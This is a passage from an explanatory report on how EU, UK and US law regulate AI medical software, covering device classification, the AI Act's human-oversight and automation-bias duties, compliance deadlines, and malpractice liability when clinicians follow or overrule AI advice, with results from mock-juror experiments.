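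Rule 11 does not mention who uses the software, so the analysis starts the same way if the tool sends its list to a patient. But the table in the guidance is adapted from a framework by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. Under that framework, a serious condition counts as critical when lay people use the software without support from a specialist. A notified body that applied this reasoning would put the patient version in class IIb.

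| | For a doctor | For a patient |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exempt if it meets the four criteria | Device |
| EU class | Probably IIa | IIa, or IIb if lay use makes the condition critical |
| Instructions | Can assume medical training | Must suit someone without it |
| Usability testing | With clinicians | With lay people |

The Regulation's general safety requirements depend more on who the user is. A manufacturer has to reduce the risk of errors in using the device, taking into account its users' knowledge and training. If they are lay people, the device should also, where appropriate, let them check that it is working properly and warn them when it has not produced a valid result. The patient's version might therefore list no diagnoses until she had entered her blood test results.

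In usability testing, manufacturers usually watch typical users carry out tasks where a mistake could be dangerous. The Regulation does not specifically require these tests to include planted errors, so a test might show only that doctors can operate the controls, and not whether they would notice an error.

### The duty of human oversight

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Under Rule 11, this includes nearly all software that advises on diagnosis or treatment. Taylor Wessing reports that a political agreement in May 2026 confirmed that the Act's high-risk rules apply to devices already heavily regulated, which companies had questioned.

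The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias), particularly if it gives recommendations.

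The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The deployer's main duty under the article is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The manufacturer of a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms would have to give radiologists a way to reject a mark, explain which cancers the program tends to miss, and warn about automation bias. It could also specify measures for the hospital to carry out, such as having radiologists examine each image before seeing the marks.

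The hospital would have to choose radiologists trained to use the program and with the authority to disagree with it. It would also have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the program and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital had reason to think the program was dangerous even when used as instructed, it would have to stop using it and alert the manufacturer and the authorities. It would not necessarily have to tell patients, because Article 26 requires deployers to inform people about AI-assisted decisions only for systems on a separate list, which does not include ordinary diagnostic devices.

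A medical licence would presumably count as evidence of competence, but it does not show that a radiologist knows where the program fails. "Necessary support" might include enough time to check the images, though the Article does not mention time or set a maximum workload, and it leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources.

Under the EU AI Act, two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule. The Act has no similar rule for medicine, so a screening programme could replace its second reader with AI and still comply, as long as the remaining radiologist could oversee the software effectively.

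### Proof that oversight works

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They warn that manufacturers may treat the duty as a requirement to notify users. A manufacturer could add a sentence to the manual about the danger of relying on the software too much and consider the duty fulfilled. This would probably achieve little, since neither the warning given to the Australian students nor the training given to the Pakistani physicians prevented automation bias.

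Laux and Ruschemeier interpret Article 14 more strictly. It requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so they think a manufacturer has to assess whether its measures actually make people aware of the bias. This reading is reasonable, but a manufacturer could reply that the Article requires it only to "enable" awareness, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". The courts cannot settle the question until the duty applies.

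Even under the stricter reading, the Act does not set a minimum for *d*, the share of the software's errors that clinicians catch. Device law requires clinical evidence that software performs as the manufacturer claims, but this evidence may come mostly from tests of the software's accuracy. A manufacturer could therefore know *e*, the software's error rate, quite precisely but *d* only roughly.

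The Act mentions automation bias only in the manufacturer's duties, although hospitals control some of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier note that these include workload, training and working conditions. They argue that courts should read the two Articles together, so that a hospital must also make its staff aware of the bias as far as it controls the causes. Otherwise a hospital could give radiologists too little time to check every image carefully, even though the manufacturer had warned them to do so.

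An authority would find it hard to prove a breach from a single missed cancer, because it could not tell whether automation bias was responsible. Based on the figures from the eye-tracking experiment, when a radiologist using AI misses a cancer that the software also missed, there is nearly an even chance that she would have missed it without AI.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect such cases to depend on expert testimony. For example, an expert could check the time stamps on a clinician's decisions for signs of inattention. This would expose a doctor who approved 50 drug orders in two minutes, but it would be less useful for mammograms, which experienced readers often finish in under half a minute. The logs may also no longer exist. Article 26 requires them to be kept for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose makes that appropriate, but an interval cancer can appear two years after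 a screening.

The hospital could instead measure oversight across many cases. Sánchez suggests studying how often clinicians override the software, but warns that a rate near zero could mean that they accept everything or that the software is very accurate. A higher rate can be just as misleading. When the Kenyan clinicians rejected red alerts, most of the advice they rejected was safe, so their rejections were not good evidence of healthy scepticism. A hospital would have to check whether the advice was right, at least in a sample of cases, before it could learn much from the override rate.

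Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that, because the Act mentions only excessive reliance, a manufacturer might protect itself by encouraging clinicians to distrust the software. That would raise *o*, the share of the software's right answers that clinicians reject, and patients could lose much of the software's benefit.

### The timetable

The duties were due to apply to most AI medical devices from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on the separate list, which includes software for triaging emergency patients, must comply from 2 December 2027. The EU delayed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

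Many products will have longer to comply, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline only if the design later changes significantly. The exception covers every copy of a program, so a manufacturer that sells one copy in July 2028 could keep selling the program to new hospitals for years without meeting the new requirements. Those hospitals would also be exempt from the deployer duties in Article 26 for that program.

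If public authorities are the intended users, both the manufacturer and the deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic and a public hospital could therefore have different duties for the same software, depending on whether the hospital counts as a public authority. The exception may also discourage improvements. A manufacturer whose program misses too many cancers might put off a major redesign because the new version would have to meet the full requirements.

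Until the high-risk rules apply, a hospital's main duty under the Act when its staff use medical AI is to support their "AI literacy". The European Union weakened this duty in the same amendment. Organisations must now take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The European Commission can also narrow the manufacturer's duties, including those under Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. Dropping Article 14 on this basis would be hard to justify, because the Medical Device Regulation has no rule on automation bias. The power does not cover hospitals' duties under Article 26.

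In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed a revision of the device rules that would reduce the burden on manufacturers and let some software move to a lower risk class. It would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply directly, so requirements for AI would have to come through device law. The July amendment made this change for machinery, but Mondaq reports that medical devices did not get a comparable exemption and will probably remain subject to both sets of rules. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the Commission's proposal before it can take effect.

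### Heavy rules and light oversight

Manufacturers complain that they will have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The European Union partly accepted this in its amendment, calling the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The costs fall hardest on small companies. A start-up with a useful tool that warns doctors about drug interactions might sell it in the United States without review, while in the EU it would first need an assessment by a notified body.

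The duplication is smaller than it first appears, because the same assessment covers both laws and a manufacturer can add AI-specific risks to the risk management that device law already requires. Much of the remaining work also has a clear purpose. For example, it includes an independent check of the software's accuracy, which the American exemption does not require.

Other critics think the rules rely too much on human oversight. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Sánchez argues that a clinician can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. This is somewhat unfair to Article 14, since a signature alone would not meet a duty of effective oversight. But a hospital's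 records would usually look the same whether or not the doctor had examined the recommendation, so the signature may be all that an inspector sees.

This second criticism is more serious for patient safety. The rules can require many documents about oversight without producing any evidence that it works. A test with planted errors would provide some evidence. The Pakistani trial suggests that a few dozen physicians could be enough for such a test, which should be affordable for a company that sells to many hospitals. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, and those standards could describe such a test.

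### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, medical software falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives and do not include Rule 11. Northern Ireland applies the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the regulator for the whole country.

Under the older rules, much of the software that suggests diagnoses is class I, so its manufacturer can sell it without an independent assessment. The tool for painful joints could therefore be class I in England and class IIa in France. Since 2022 the British government has planned to move riskier software into higher classes, using the same international framework as the EU's guidance. Britain also accepts many devices certified under EU rules, so a British hospital may use software that has passed the stricter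 assessment.

In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team", not just the software. This is a better aim than making users aware of automation bias, because manufacturers can measure the team's performance by comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the software.

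In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators test new products together to find gaps in the rules. The first group of products included a language model that answers clinicians' questions using national guidelines, and a system that monitors other AI tools in hospitals. Such monitoring could detect a gradual loss of accuracy in those tools.

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. These duties help mainly with errors that someone recognises. If a doctor and her software both miss a cancer, it may be diagnosed later without anyone realising that the software missed it.

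English hospitals already have a duty somewhat like the one in Article 26. Under the National Health Service safety standard DCB0160, an organisation that introduces clinical software must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a record of hazards and the measures taken against them. A hospital could list automation bias as a hazard and audit how often its doctors accept wrong advice, although the standard does not specify how many errors doctors must catch.

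In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which includes clinicians, patient representatives and technology companies. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist who studies medical AI. The commission took public evidence until early February 2026 on questions including how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. Its recommendations were due in 2026. The commission can only advise the MHRA, so new legal duties for manufacturers or hospitals would require further legislation.

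## Malpractice claims when clinicians follow or overrule AI

A patient injured after a clinician used AI can sue the clinician, and perhaps the hospital or the developer. Courts have decided very few such cases, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors. These mock jurors have tended to judge doctors more harshly for overruling AI that was right than for following AI that was wrong.

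### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence case, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. A wrong diagnosis is a breach only if the doctor's care fell below the standard of care, which traditionally means the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some American courts now ask instead what a reasonable physician would have done, according to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*.

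In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether there was a breach, after hearing from experts hired by each side. Many claims settle before trial, but the likely verdict affects the size of the settlement. In Germany, the court appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

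### The four outcomes

Price, Gerke and Cohen applied these rules to AI in a 2019 article in *JAMA*. In their example, an AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and her doctor follows or overrules it. The recommended dose may be standard or unusual, and it may be right or wrong for her.

| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | No injury, so no claim | Injury; doctor liable if the AI had recommended standard care |
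| AI is wrong | Injury; doctor liable if the AI had recommended non-standard care | No injury, so no claim |

Each cell covers two scenarios, one with standard advice and one with unusual advice. The doctor is liable in only two of the eight scenarios, and in both she gave non-standard care that harmed the patient. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises what appears to be the same analysis, according to which physicians would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care.

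On this view, the AI's advice makes no legal difference by itself. Doctors best protect themselves from liability by following the AI only when it recommends the usual treatment, even if an unusual treatment would have been better. Price and colleagues therefore suggested that the law might discourage doctors from using AI to personalise treatment.

AI has since become much more common. In a survey of 1,007 American clinicians, 89% had used it for work in the past year, but only 20% had received any formal training (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). Much of this use was looking up information, so the survey does not show that following an AI's diagnosis has become standard care. But the standard of care depends partly on what other doctors do, so if most radiologists start investigating every AI flag, one who dismisses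 a flag without investigating may be in breach.

### Mock jurors and the chemotherapy case

Tobia and colleagues tested the 2019 analysis on 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each participant read one version of the chemotherapy case, in which the patient always came to harm, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court-appointed experts.

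| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed AI, gave standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Overruled AI, gave non-standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed AI, gave non-standard care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overruled AI, gave standard care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In both American samples, the last row scored significantly lower than the first, although both doctors gave standard care. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give an unusual dose and gave the usual one scored no higher than a doctor who followed that advice. Participants seem to have given doctors credit both for standard care and for following the AI.

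Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. But Richard Anderson, who heads the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, argues in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that following AI advice that departs from standard care can put a physician at legal risk. His concern is reasonable, because a real jury would also hear an expert testify that the treatment was abnormal.

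The effect may also be shrinking. Among Americans, the gap between following and overruling standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

The design also reproduces a bias of real trials. Because the patient always came to harm, the AI had been right in every case where participants read about a doctor overruling it. A doctor who overrules the AI wisely ten times and unwisely once may be sued over the unwise decision, and the jury may never hear about the other ten.

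### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

In radiology experiments, researchers asked participants for judgments closer to a verdict. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported some of the results for Axios in November, and its figures match those from a trial by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that *NEJM AI* published in June 2025. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

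| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but a correct AI flag raised the share who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with no AI. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong did not hurt the radiologist and may have helped slightly, though the 6-point difference could be due to chance.

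Participants were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Bettelheim reports that this also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. Error rates are clearly relevant there, because a juror who knows only that the AI's flag was correct in this case may think the radiologist careless, even if most of the AI's flags are false. But participants who knew the error rates were also more forgiving of a radiologist who had agreed with a wrong AI, although she had been no more careful. A lawyer could argue the opposite, that a radiologist who knew the AI missed bleeds should have looked harder.

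Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result can also affect how people judge a radiologist's liability. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled the AI's correct flag and missed a brain bleed. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient. The share was 53% (74 of 140) when she had first read it without AI and then again with it. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

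Reading twice takes time, and AJMC (2026) points out that no one knows whether doing so would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading twice could also conflict with designs that work well for patients, such as the single reading with AI that most mammograms had in the MASAI trial. A hospital worried about lawsuits might add a reading without AI and lose some of the time that AI saves.

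In all of these experiments, people judged a short written summary. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, so the percentages cannot be used to predict how often doctors would lose in court.

### The incentive to defer

A doctor's risk of liability depends on the chance that her decision harms the patient and the chance that a jury blames her if it does. In an invented example, juries find against 50% of doctors who follow wrong advice and 70% of those who overrule right advice, and both mistakes cause the same harm. A doctor thinks the AI is 55% likely to be wrong. Her patient would be better off if she overruled it, but her own risk would be lower if she followed it:

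Follow: 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5%

Overrule: 0.45 × 0.70 = 31.5%

In this example, following the AI is legally safer for the doctor until she is more than 58% sure it is wrong. So the incentive changes only close decisions, and a doctor who is confident the AI is wrong still has good legal reason to overrule it.

The pressure is greater when one mistake is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than the other. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she overrules the tool, she has to document and justify her decision not to do a biopsy. An unnecessary biopsy will probably not lead to a lawsuit, but a missed cancer might, so she may order the biopsy even if she is 90% sure that the tool is wrong. Doctors practised this kind of defensive medicine before AI, but the flag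 leaves a record that a lawyer can show to a jury.

If doctors respond to this incentive, they will reject fewer of the AI's correct answers but also catch fewer of its errors. Malpractice law would then weaken the check that American device law and the European duty of human oversight depend on.

No study appears to have tested whether fear of a lawsuit makes clinicians defer to AI. The clinicians who followed wrong advice in the experiments that Sánchez reviews had no patients who could sue them, so some deference occurs even without a legal incentive. Two other sources discuss legal risk, but neither shows what doctors do with a particular patient. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, participants were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's. Johns Hopkins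 Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes theoretical models of how the threat of lawsuits affects doctors' decisions to use AI.

Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors calculate their liability in each case, but think legal risk may still influence them through hospital policies and insurers' advice. Researchers could test the direct effect of legal risk by giving doctors cases with planted AI errors and telling a randomly chosen half of the doctors that the law protects them if they overrule the AI. If that half caught more of the errors, fear of liability would be one reason doctors follow incorrect AI advice.

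### The first claims and referrals

Anderson told KevinMD that he had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits. An older case about software, which came before the Supreme Court of Alabama in 2023, concerned a patient who died after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

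Sokol wrote in a September 2026 *BMJ* opinion article that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, had received claims naming AI as a possible factor. There seems to be no published count of these claims, and a patient's allegation does not show that AI caused the injury.

Figures are firmer for complaints to professional regulators, which decide whether a clinician is fit to practise and do not award compensation. HSJ (2026) reports that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026, and one of the five had led to a full investigation.

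These small numbers are weak evidence that harm is rare. A patient may not know that her doctor used AI, and a missed cancer can take years to appear. Even after it does, she would need to learn what the software had shown before she could blame the doctor for following or overruling it.

### Hospitals and developers

Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* that British medical defence organisations say faulty AI is no defence to negligence. A legal commentator quoted in The Hospitalist says that a clinician who relied on a software prompt and ignored the examination and test results would give the patient a very strong argument.

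A hospital may be liable for its own choices, such as buying a poorly tested product or giving staff too little time to check its output. Capsticks' *Medical Malpractice Insurance Forward View 2026* raises the question of whether a British healthcare organisation has a non-delegable duty of care, which it cannot pass on to a supplier. NHS Resolution (2026) confirms that its schemes cover NHS care involving AI. This cover should reduce the financial pressure on NHS clinicians to defer to AI, but it does not protect them from a complaint to their regulator.

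NHS Resolution also notes that a manufacturer may be liable under product liability law if its AI fails or malfunctions. Product liability is usually strict, so a patient has to prove that a defect caused her injury but not that anyone was careless. But courts in England and Wales have held that software on its own is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026). AI built into a physical product would be covered. The European Union is extending its product liability law to AI.

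The American exemption for some clinical decision support determines whether the FDA regulates the software, not whether a patient can sue its developer. No court appears to have ruled on how the exemption affects such claims, and it could help or hurt the developer. A developer could argue, as in Alabama, that it designed the software for a doctor who would review the advice independently, so the doctor's decision caused the injury. But federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, and the developer of exempt software could not use that defence.

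Courts may be growing less willing to excuse developers from liability. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

### Proposals for sharing liability

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a new policy on 9 November 2026. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA wants laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice. The AMA also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a tool, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for resulting errors, along with the vendor.

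Protecting doctors who overrule AI from malpractice claims would directly reduce the incentive to defer. However, it could also protect a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag without looking at the scan. The law could limit protection to doctors who record their reasons, but that would add to the paperwork that already discourages them from overruling AI.

The AMA also wants to protect doctors who use AI as intended. If intended use includes checking the AI's advice, doctors and patients will still argue in court about whether the doctor checked it properly. If it does not, doctors will have less legal reason to check.

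Moving liability to developers would give them more reason to find and fix errors, which they can do across thousands of patients. The AMA would also require them to carry enough insurance and disclose performance data. Those data could give juries the error rates that changed verdicts in Bernstein's experiment. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers monitor their systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

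In Britain, Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, wants law reform because it fears that clinicians will become a "liability sink" for errors they had little power to prevent. Phillips sees the appeal of strict liability, since it can be hard to prove how an opaque system caused an injury. But she also cites the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, which considers negligence more flexible because a court can consider what each party should have done.

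Strict liability would also leave some patients without compensation. Suppose a developer accurately states that its software misses 13% of cancers. A woman whose cancer is among them may struggle to prove that the product was defective, and if an ordinary careful radiologist would also have missed the cancer, she has no negligence claim either. A no-fault scheme could compensate her without deciding whether the doctor or the software was to blame, but it would need funding. It would also put less pressure on doctors and developers to avoid mistakes, unless regulators investigated the errors separately.
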